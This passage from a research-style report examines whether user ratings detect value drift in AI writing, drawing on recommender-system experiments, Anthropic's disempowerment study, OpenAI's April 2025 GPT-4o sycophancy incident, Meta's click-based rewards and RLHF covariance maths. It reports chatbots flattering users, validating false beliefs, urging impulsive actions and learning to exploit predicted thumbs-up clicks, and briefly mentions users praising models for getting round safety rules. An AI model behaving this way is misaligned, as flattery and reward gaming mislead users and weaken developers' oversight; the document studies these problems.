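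These people had gone to a forum to discuss the problem, so their posts can't show how many users notice it. Noticing it also doesn't always lower approval. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted an affirming response. Such a user might recognise the flattery and still click thumbs-up.

### What the ratings were following

The cases make more sense if we separate what people could see from the result that researchers measured.

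| Ratings and results | Task | What people could see | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | Advice on a dispute | Whether the reply took their side | What would have happened if they had apologised |
| Opposite directions | Open-source coding in early 2025 | How the work went with AI | How long the same task would have taken without it |
| No clear relation | Debugging | Their program's scores as they worked | How far they would have got with the other chatbot |
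| No clear relation | University courses | The course as a whole | How much they would have learned without AI |
| Same direction | Classroom tutoring | How pupils responded to the AI's suggestions | How pupils would do in the next unit |
| Same direction | Essays from highlighted articles | How much of the work they had done themselves | Little that the questions asked about |

The policy discussions fit only loosely among the opposite cases, because nobody measured accuracy and satisfaction in the same conversations.

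People can usefully rate a result they can't see if it usually accompanies something they can see. A tutor doesn't know how a pupil will do next week but can tell whether the pupil is following the explanation. In personal disputes, how good a reply felt was a misleading sign, because the replies that felt best left people least willing to make amends. In the debugging task, both chatbots seemed helpful, so the students had little basis for rating them differently.

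Value drift resembles the harder cases, because to rate it the teacher would have to compare her letter with one she never wrote. She can see that the prose has become smoother, but in the British opinion experiment the clearer paragraphs also made their writers seem more extreme. Her answer would depend less on how smooth the prose seems if she were asked about something she can observe, such as whether the letter still includes her request that the council drop the plan.

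These studies can't establish how often ratings miss a problem. Researchers usually design such experiments because they suspect a problem, and several deliberately built a chatbot that would cause one. An assistant that works well and gets good reviews is less likely to become the subject of a paper. Ratings would presumably have dropped if an assistant had produced gibberish or refused to answer, but the main experiments compared assistants that all seemed competent.

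## What did recommender systems learn about clicks, surveys and values?

Social media and video companies have spent more than a decade comparing what people use with what they say they like. Their *recommender systems*, the programs that choose which posts or videos each user sees, at first learned mainly from engagement. Several companies later added surveys because people also click on things they don't value. The surveys corrected some of the distortion from clicks. But in the best-documented case, ranking posts by people's survey answers left their hostility towards political opponents roughly unchanged.

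### From clicks to surveys

*On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) describes how clicks can mislead. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on several videos of fans in their bedrooms talking about the match before finding any tennis. YouTube added viewing time to its signals in 2012, and the number of views immediately fell by 20%. But viewing time can also mislead, because people sometimes stay up late watching random videos they later wish they had skipped. So YouTube also asks users to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". YouTube's help page, *How YouTube recommendations work*, lists these surveys among the main signals.

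Other companies had similar reasons. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and collects public evidence on the same questions. In one test, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer penalties for clickbait and other low-quality material. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. A company that stopped the test after a month would have chosen the feed that people ended up using less.

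Few people answer surveys, so a platform can't rank every post by real answers. It asks a small random sample of users about particular posts, trains a model to predict the answers, and applies the model to all the posts it might show. It then combines the predicted answers with predicted clicks and other signals in a weighted sum, and ranks the posts with the highest totals first.

A survey's influence on a recommender system depends on the weight the company gives it. Suppose a video about a celebrity feud has a 10% predicted chance of a click and a 30% predicted chance of a high survey rating, while a cookery video has 8% and 50%. On clicks alone, the feud video comes first. If the company adds the rating with a weight of 0.2, the feud video scores 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 and the cookery video scores 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18, so the cookery video comes first. With a weight of 0.05, the feud video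 would stay on top.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys. Like a reward model's scores, the predictions stand in for the answers of people who weren't asked, and they are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Such predictions can still improve a feed on average, but they are a poor guide to what one person thinks of one post. Some participants also found that the same model performed differently on different subjects, such as cats and politics.

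The surveys have one clear advantage over clicks. A small share of users produces most of a platform's engagement, whereas a random survey also reaches people who rarely click.

Survey answers depend heavily on the question. Workshop participants had often found large differences between people's answers when asked whether they liked a post and when asked whether it was "good for the world". People rarely gave ratings below four on five-point scales. YouTube at one point responded by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

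Companies can also choose a survey question because of the answers it produces. According to former employees, Facebook settled on "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change to the ranking. The answers still come from users, but the results partly reflect what the company wanted to find.

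YouTube sometimes overrules survey answers. It says it doesn't want to recommend videos claiming the Earth is flat, even though someone may be very satisfied with them. For news and science, it uses a standard separate from both clicks and satisfaction. Human evaluators judge whether videos are accurate and come from reputable sources, and models extend those judgements to the rest of the site.

### Why more use can mean less benefit

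Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that the trouble with clicks could arise even if a platform cared only about making people happy and not about advertising. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been the right thing to do.

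In their mathematical model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to visit the platform. It gets an average value of v from each post until it has had enough, and after each post there is a probability q that it wants another. The impulsive self doesn't plan. After each post there is a probability p that it goes straight on to the next one, whatever the reflective self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Each post also costs the user 1 unit, which is the value of whatever else they could have done with the time. Then, for anyone who visits:

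average posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the user wanted. The second covers the part after they had had enough but kept scrolling, when each post gives them nothing and lowers their net benefit by 1. If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self stays away.

Here are four invented feeds, all with v = 3.

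| Feed | q | p | Posts per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to stop scrolling | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Much harder to stop scrolling | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the changes double the length of a visit from 5 posts to 10. One doubles the user's benefit and the other halves it, but a platform that measures only length can't tell them apart. If the platform keeps making the original feed more moreish, visits lengthen to 15 posts, where the user gets no net benefit. Beyond that the user quits, so the platform sees use rise steadily and then suddenly drop to zero.

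A survey after each visit could distinguish the two feeds, because people would report an average benefit of about 20 on one and 5 on the other. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest looking at how satisfaction changes with the length of a visit. They prove that when p is larger than q, benefit eventually falls as visits get longer, so the platform could take this decline as a warning that its content is too moreish.

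The warning can be hard to see, though. In the feed with p = 5/6, the formulas imply that average benefit rises with visit length up to about 25 posts, because longer visits also tend to contain more posts that the user wanted. Only about 4% of visits are longer. Someone who looked only at the other 96% would find people happier after longer visits, even though this feed gives them half the benefit of the original feed. It is safer to change the feed for a random group and compare that group's answers with everyone else's.

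In the model, the reflective self's preferences are what the user really wants, and the feed never changes them. The model therefore leaves out adaptive preferences, such as those of someone who has gradually come to enjoy insults because of a feed.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

The most direct comparison of engagement with stated preferences comes from Twitter, now called X. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They used this chronological feed as the baseline because it reflects whom people chose to follow. Each person then answered questions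 about all the tweets, in random order.

The tweets that Twitter's ranking selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and contained more *out-group animosity*, meaning hostility towards people on the other side of politics, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading the selected tweets, readers felt angrier (by 0.27 standard deviations) and felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17). The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tweets.

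The researchers also asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, people rated the selected tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, but they rated the selected political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking, so for political posts, stated preference conflicted with use. A company that averaged the ratings over the whole feed would have seen mild approval and missed the lower ratings for political tweets.

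These are differences between tweets at one moment, and they may not lead to lasting changes in people's attitudes. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also had to consider every tweet, including some they would normally have scrolled past.

### Ranking by what people said they wanted

Milli and colleagues then tested how the feed would change if Twitter selected tweets using these answers. They scored the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and built a new feed from the ten highest, breaking ties at random. Tweets in this stated-preference feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than those in the engagement-based feed. They were also less partisan and contained less out-group animosity.

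Almost all of the reduction in animosity came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The feed also became less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. Compared with the engagement-based feed, it made no significant difference to how people felt about either side after reading.

Asking people what they wanted therefore corrected part of the distortion from clicks, since they saw less of the anger they said they didn't want. But it didn't reduce hostility towards their opponents, and it may have made their feeds more one-sided. One reason could be that people rated the tweets one at a time. Someone can sensibly say no to each tweet that insults their party without ever deciding that they want to hear less from the other side. The one-sidedness only shows when the ten tweets are considered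 together, so it can't be seen in any single answer.

People can reasonably avoid reading insults, and some might have chosen the one-sided feed even if they had seen the overall pattern. The result may also depend on the small pool of tweets. About half of the 20 came from the engagement-based ranking, which favoured hostile tweets, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents for people to say yes to. The pattern may be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people's own racial or religious group.

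They also tried a different way of breaking ties. When a person had given several tweets the same score, the ranking favoured those without out-group animosity instead of ordering them at random. This greatly reduced hostility, and the feed no longer contained more material from the reader's own side than the other two feeds did. Because the change affected only ties, people's stated preferences for the ten tweets were just as high as before. At least in this small pool, a much less hostile feed could fit people's answers equally well, but random tie-breaking did not favour it.

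### Feeds reranked by values

Researchers have since changed real feeds themselves, based on the values that posts express. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; later version in *Science*, 2025). Their browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. For a week during the 2024 American election campaign, it moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. A total of 1,256 people completed the experiment.

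People who saw fewer of the posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Engagement did not change significantly in either case. People with the less hostile feed also reported 5 points less anger out of 100 while reading, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

The researchers measured emotions and engagement rather than satisfaction. When they asked whether the extension had affected people's experience of X, 74.2% said they hadn't noticed any effect. That figure includes the control groups, whose posts stayed in their original order, so it overstates how many people missed a real change. But the people who did report an effect didn't notice why their attitudes had shifted, and guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made.

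In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test that did ask people about their experiences. For six months around the same election, 9,386 people used Facebook, X and Reddit with either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. The researchers measured *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly people felt about their own party than the other one, and how much more comfortable they were with friends from their own party. Across the five alternatives, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and an index of user experience fell by 0.038.

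The average hides differences between the feeds:

- **Moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down** reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations, with no significant change in reported experience.
- **Adding posts from reliable news outlets** reduced polarization by 0.044, but reported experience got worse by 0.068.
- **Replacing political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of each party** made reported experience worse by 0.064, with no significant change in polarization.

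So satisfaction didn't reliably change along with attitudes. A company that kept only the changes its users liked would have dropped the added news, which had the largest estimated effect on polarization. It would also have had no reason to favour the first feed over the normal one, because people's reports showed no clear difference between them.

All of these effects are tiny, and the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest change in experience for a single feed. The experience index is also only a loose measure of satisfaction. It is based on questions about whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience, or seen content that was "bad for the world". Someone who had read about a war could answer yes to the last question without minding that the story was in their feed.

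Engagement was no better a guide. Across the five feeds, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X.

Such changes may be even less likely to show up in companies' general satisfaction surveys. The platforms that Cunningham and colleagues consulted agreed that most changes to ranking moved overall satisfaction too little to detect reliably. When Facebook redesigned its feed in 2018 to promote "meaningful social interactions", the share of people giving the highest satisfaction rating rose by only 0.5%. Asking about a particular post, or about the last session, is usually more informative than asking what people think of the platform.

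### A baseline that has already moved

Milli and colleagues treated the chronological feed as what people would see without the ranking. But people often follow accounts they discovered through the ranking, so the ranking can still affect what appears in the chronological feed.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks. The algorithm was X's own, so the experiment doesn't test a feed designed around values. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. It had no significant effect on their wellbeing. Wellbeing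 is much broader than satisfaction with a feed, but a company that tracked it would not have detected the shift in views.

Switching the algorithm off did not move people's views back. People who had been given the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative activists and kept following them after it was switched off, which probably explains part of why their views did not move back. A researcher who only switched the algorithm off would have concluded that it had no effect on opinions.

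Something similar could happen with writing. After someone has used an AI assistant for a year, even a letter they write without it may contain some of the assistant's habits and arguments. Comparing their assisted writing with that letter would then underestimate the drift the assistant has caused.

### Where the comparison with AI writing fails

A feed selects other people's words, while a writing assistant changes the user's own. An angry post in the retired teacher's feed might annoy her or even change her mind, but it can't misstate her opinion to the council. The feed experiments are therefore more like the studies in which slanted autocomplete changed people's opinions than like the edit that softened her letter.

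The difference also affects what counts as a mistake. To say that a feed is too hostile or too one-sided, someone has to decide how much hostility or disagreement people ought to see, and users may reasonably object to the answer. Her letter is mistaken because it misrepresents her own view, which someone can see without deciding whether closing the high street is a good idea. In this respect, a company could correct drift in writing with less risk of imposing its values than by reranking a feed.

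On the other hand, a bad edit is harder to isolate than a bad post. Someone can say no to one angry tweet and yes to the next, but the teacher gets the smoother prose and the softer ending in a single letter and gives one rating for both. If she doesn't notice the softer ending, she also sends it under her own name, whereas scrolling past a post doesn't commit her to anything.

People also scroll more impulsively than they read a letter they are about to send. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, surveys help because they capture people's reflective preferences, which clicks can miss. Many ratings of AI writing already come from people who were asked what they think, although the thumbs ratings that chatbot users volunteer fall somewhere between clicks and surveys. AI companies that rely on these ratings therefore have less to gain from asking users whether they liked the result. They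 are more exposed to the problem that remained on Twitter after Milli and colleagues used people's answers to choose posts, when each choice looked reasonable but the feed as a whole still favored one side.

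## What have thumbs ratings rewarded in real chatbots?

Claude users have clicked thumbs-up more often than average on conversations that could distort their beliefs or take personal decisions away from them. ChatGPT users' clicks probably helped make a model more flattering in April 2025, although OpenAI says other changes also contributed. Unlike most of the writing experiments, both cases involve people using a chatbot for their own purposes. Neither includes a comparison with people working without AI, so they can show which kinds of conversation people approved of but can't measure value drift directly.

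### Conversations that could mislead their users

The Claude evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who looked for conversations with what they call *disempowerment potential*. These are conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, a chatbot might confirm someone's suspicion that the neighbours are spying on them. Someone might repeatedly ask it whether their partner is a bad person and accept each verdict, or have it write every message to that partner and send them all unchanged. The study measured potential because researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what the user's own values are, and some people who send an AI-written message mean every word of it.

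The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model, to remove conversations that were clearly technical or factual. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This standard is loose because a rating of moderate meets it when the human chose mild, and the analysis of thumbs ratings treats those two levels differently.

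Severe cases were rare in a random sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic, which makes Claude, estimates their rates at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases of each kind occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

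The retired teacher's conversation would probably have been rated none or mild, since she only asked for a grammar edit. The study is therefore better evidence about people who hand over a lot of their judgement than about people whose "no" is lost in a light edit.

### What users approved of

Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer than ordinary ones. Sharma and colleagues ran the same classification on 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% had a thumbs-up and the rest a thumbs-down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a thumbs-up rate above that average, and the pattern was consistent across subjects. Because the average was already near 80%, the difference can't have been more than about 20 percentage points.

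The researchers then looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message. Ratings of these conversations differed greatly depending on the kind of harm.

| Kind of potential | Severe cases in the random sample | Thumbs-up rate when potential was moderate or severe | Thumbs-up rate when there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
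| Delegated value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Well below average |
| Delegated actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Well below average |

People who had sent partners and relatives messages written or coached by Claude wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I regretted it instantly". Some had been blocked or had made a family conflict worse. By contrast, most of those who had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies kept believing in them, even after ending relationships or losing money. They had no reason to click thumbs-down, because they thought the chatbot had told them the truth.

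So thumbs ratings seem to reflect harm that users notice. But some of this contrast comes from how the classifier identified cases. It often identified harmful actions by the user's regret, and people who express regret are likely to be unhappy with the chatbot. It identified adopted beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from people who are pleased. Sharma and colleagues also found no cases of harm from delegated value judgements in the random sample, so the low rating for such cases may be based on few conversations.

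The finding about false beliefs is still useful. People can feel grateful to a chatbot whether it helped them see the truth or misled them, and their thumbs-up looks the same in both cases.

The main result has a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues told the screening model to look for users who accepted everything without pushback or seemed unusually grateful, and to set aside practical conversations in which users corrected the AI's mistakes. Presumably, grateful users are more likely to click thumbs-up and users correcting mistakes are more likely to click thumbs-down. Flagged conversations might therefore have had better ratings even if the risky replies had no effect on approval. For distorted beliefs, the researchers could check this by having the classifier judge the chatbot's claims without seeing how the user reacted.

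It is also unclear what users were approving of. Claude's thumbs buttons appear under each reply, but Sharma and colleagues classified the whole conversation up to the rated reply. Someone might confide in the chatbot for fifty messages, then click thumbs-up for a good recipe at the end. Users also didn't see the reply a more cautious chatbot would have given, and they might have liked it just as much. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal advice suggest that the preference for a supportive reply can be fairly mild. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained to predict human preferences neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged such replies.

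### Who bothers to click

Users rarely rate what an AI writes. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. The developers clicked a thumb on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), and in only 2% of conversations. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users of a public website that reviews research papers with AI gave a thumbs-up to 1.5% of the AI's comments and a thumbs-down to 1.0%.

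A small random sample can be accurate, as with the surveys that social media companies send out, but thumbs ratings aren't random because users choose when to click. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) argues that users mostly respond when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. It cites a deployed chatbot whose ratings implied that 34% of its answers were good, when the corrected figure was 83%. A gap that large would require unhappy users to be nine to ten times as likely to click as happy ones.

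Claude's ratings, at nearly 80% positive, don't show such an obvious surplus of complaints. The balance of praise and complaints also depends on how people express them. Nam and colleagues had a model judge the tone of the Google developers' messages, and it classed about 7% as negative and 1% as positive. A frustrated developer has to explain what went wrong to get a better answer, while a satisfied one can carry on working, so the messages probably make users seem less happy with the assistant than they were.

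Selective clicking could even produce a result like the one for Claude when users are equally satisfied in every kind of conversation. Suppose that 90% of people are satisfied in both ordinary and flagged conversations. In ordinary ones, unhappy users are 2.25 times as likely to click as happy users, because they want a bug fixed. In flagged ones, both are equally likely to click. Then:

thumbs-up rate in ordinary conversations = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 2.25) = 80%

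thumbs-up rate in flagged conversations = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

These numbers are invented, but people have reasons to behave differently in personal conversations. Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down in Claude sends the conversation to Anthropic. Someone who regrets a humiliating message to an ex-partner may not want to share it, even anonymously. They may also never reopen the conversation, which would leave their earlier thumbs-up in place.

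Selection also makes trends hard to interpret. The share of Claude ratings that were positive rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over roughly the same period. Sharma and colleagues point out that as models improve, fewer people have a basic failure to complain about, so personal conversations make up more of the remaining ratings. The kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed too. The two increases are therefore not enough to show that Claude became more harmful and people liked it more.

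Some replies also attract more clicks than others regardless of quality, a problem that *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) tries to correct. Praise can also reward things the developer doesn't want. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied praise that people typed into their conversations. On a website where visitors test rival models, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get round a model's safety rules, and users praised the model for complying. In logs from a free chatbot that people used for everyday tasks, requests that led to praise were clearer and more demanding than average, so the same praise could mean different things on the two sites.

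Thumbs-down clicks are perhaps easier to interpret. On the paper-review site, 71% of the comments that got a thumbs-down raised false problems, nitpicked or demanded unreasonable detail. Researchers know their own papers, so they can spot a false criticism. The teacher could likewise have judged the new ending of her letter if she had noticed it.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of thumbs ratings affecting a chatbot is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of what happened.

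OpenAI had several improvements ready, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. The company normally tests such changes separately, then tests a model that combines them. Each of these changes had looked beneficial on its own.

The combined model also got good results on OpenAI's standard tests, though none of them specifically measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI relied on the positive test and A/B results despite the testers' unease.

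OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

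OpenAI said that the combined changes, not the thumbs ratings alone, had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said user feedback had probably amplified the shift because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

Changes that are harmless alone can cause trouble together. Suppose a candid answer earns 3 points more reward than a flattering one. Adding the thumbs signal cuts this lead by 2 points, and another change also cuts it by 2. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead by a point, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by a point, and training starts to favour it. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, and its account didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much difference the signal made.

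Users can recognise at least some flattery. Evidence from users first supported the update, but user feedback was later among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw it. Once all of ChatGPT's users were trying the model, there were many more chances for someone to get an absurd or alarming answer. A subtler tendency, such as softening letters to councils, might never have produced an answer bad enough to attract attention.

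OpenAI said it would change how it decides on launches:

- Problems with behaviour, including a model's personality, can now block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.
- The company will test new models for sycophancy before release.
- Hands-on testing will carry more weight, and in some cases volunteers will try a model first and give direct feedback.

These changes should help with problems that a tester can sense or a company has already thought to measure. But experienced testers will often find a new model slightly odd, and if OpenAI treated every such remark as a veto, it would hold back good updates too.

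### How developers have used clicks since

Meta has described similar problems with its own chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained smaller models to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up. The predictions looked promising at first because they largely agreed with a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices, but the team concluded that predicted clicks were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

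One reason was that people often gave a thumbs-up as they were leaving, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. A model rewarded for predicted clicks could learn to flatter even if users don't prefer flattery, because flattery tends to appear near the click. Han and colleagues had also seen users of Meta's chatbot give hearts as they were leaving, though the team did use predicted hearts as part of a reward.

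Users also tended to give a thumbs-up after a concrete answer but not after a clarifying question, so the prediction models scored long answers above questions. This matters for drift because asking is the simplest way for a chatbot to find out what someone means. A chatbot unsure about the teacher's ending could have asked whether she still wanted the council to drop the plan. She would probably have answered without clicking anything, and a reward based on clicks would not have credited the question.

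Other shortcuts had less to do with the reply itself. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down differed between activities such as romantic role-play and making pictures, so a prediction model could score well by identifying the activity. It could also use signs of the user's mood from earlier in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues still use thumbs-up clicks. Their models write several replies to the same message, and the team ranks these partly by predicted thumbs-up and trains on the best. This reduces the clicks' influence but doesn't remove their bias, since a reply that sounds like a fond goodbye could still rank higher. Meta's goal was also to increase engagement. The team objected to the clicks mainly because a model could exploit them, so its solution wouldn't necessarily protect what users think or value.

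Anthropic has found a way to use rated conversations that doesn't depend on whether the user approved. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked what they should do in their lives, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't.

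The company then selected conversations that users had shared by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down and in which an earlier Claude model had been sycophantic. It gave part of each conversation to a newer model, presenting the earlier replies as the newer model's own, and checked whether it would continue to be sycophantic. So a conversation with a flattering answer that a user rated thumbs-up could end up in a test where the next model scores better by answering differently.

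Anthropic did not use the clicks as the reward in the related training either. It wrote artificial conversations about relationships, had Claude produce two replies to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them against the company's written principles. Claude Opus 4.7 then showed about half as much sycophancy on relationship questions as Opus 4.6. Much else changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't credit the new training with the whole improvement. Claude models also graded the test, so any flattery they fail to recognise could have survived the training and gone undetected in the test.

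## What happens when a model is trained on ratings that do not register drift?

Training a model on ratings that don't register drift can increase the drift, reduce it or leave it unchanged. The outcome depends on whether the answers raters like tend to contain more or less drift than the model's other possible answers. Drift can increase even if raters neither want it nor notice it. For example, if raters reward confident writing, and confident drafts also tend to overstate their writers' opinions, training will make the model overstate opinions more often.

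### How training changes average drift

Take a single request, such as the retired teacher's request for a grammar edit. Write p₀(y) for the probability that the starting model replies with edit y, and r(y) for the reward that edit earns. RLHF looks for new probabilities p that earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from p₀. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best possible solution is:

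p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore reweights edits that the model could already produce. If one edit earns β more reward than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 2.7. A smaller β weakens the penalty and makes the change bigger.

Now let d(y) be the amount of drift in edit y. When differences in reward are small compared with β, exp(r/β) is roughly proportional to 1 + r/β. Putting this into the formula for p* gives:

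average drift after training ≈ average drift before training + Cov(d, r)/β

Cov(d, r) is the covariance of drift and reward across the starting model's possible edits. It is positive if edits with more drift tend to earn more reward, and negative if they tend to earn less. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves an exact version that replaces r with exp(r/β) and applies to any behaviour a researcher can score. The paper uses it to explain why training on preferences can make models more sycophantic.

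Suppose the starting model softens the teacher's conclusion in 30% of its edits. The table shows how often it would do so after training, depending on how much reward the softened edits receive.

| Reward for softened edits, compared with faithful ones | Covariance | Softened edits after light training (β = 1) | Softened edits after heavy training (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | Zero | 30% | 30% |
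| Half a point more | Positive | 41% | 76% |
| Half a point less | Negative | 21% | 5% |

If the covariance between ratings and drift is zero, training doesn't correct the drift. The model may learn to write better prose and its users may become happier, but it still softens three letters in ten. If the covariance is positive, more training makes the drift worse. Training removes drift only if the covariance is negative, which requires raters to prefer faithful edits or something that usually comes with them.

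The covariance also depends on variation in the starting model's edits. If the model softened every letter, raters would have no faithful edits to prefer, and the covariance would be zero however much they disliked softening. The simple formula is also an approximation, so it can fail when training is heavy. Shapira and colleagues show that a few replies with extremely high rewards can then dominate the result and even reverse its direction.

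### Rewarding confidence and getting extremity

Training on ratings that do not register drift can still increase it, because training reinforces traits that correlate with high ratings, whether or not raters care about those traits. Suppose raters reward only how confident a paragraph sounds. For each request, the model writes several drafts, and the developer keeps the highest-rated one. This method, called *best-of-N selection*, resembles how Meta uses predicted thumbs-up clicks to choose replies for training.

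Suppose also that confidence and extremity are jointly normal across the drafts, with a correlation of 0.6. Roughly, this means that both follow bell curves and that extremity tends to rise in a straight line with confidence. A draft one standard deviation more confident than average will then be 0.6 standard deviations more extreme, on average. The most confident of four drafts is typically 1.03 standard deviations above average in confidence, so it is on average 0.6 × 1.03 = 0.62 standard deviations above average in extremity, even though the raters never gave a point for extremity. With 16 drafts, the figures are 1.77 for confidence and 1.06 for extremity.

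Raters could dislike extremity and still get more of it. Suppose they add one point for each standard deviation of confidence and deduct 0.3 points for each standard deviation of extremity. Choosing the highest-rated of 16 drafts would still raise extremity by 0.62 standard deviations. To stop the increase, they would have to deduct 0.6 points. Many of the British writers may have made a similar trade-off when they objected to seeming more extreme but preferred paragraphs that made them seem so.

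The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption here, because it comes from readers' ratings of paragraphs by many different writers, which Röttger and colleagues collected. People with strong opinions may write more confidently, which would make confidence and extremity correlate across writers. A model's 16 drafts of one letter all start from the same opinion, so their confidence could vary without much change in extremity. If the correlation across drafts were only 0.2, choosing the best of 16 would raise extremity by 0.35 standard deviations.

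### Objectives that leave something out

Training can also damage qualities that raters ignore when those qualities compete with the ones they reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed this mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. An AI system maximises an objective that includes only some of these attributes.

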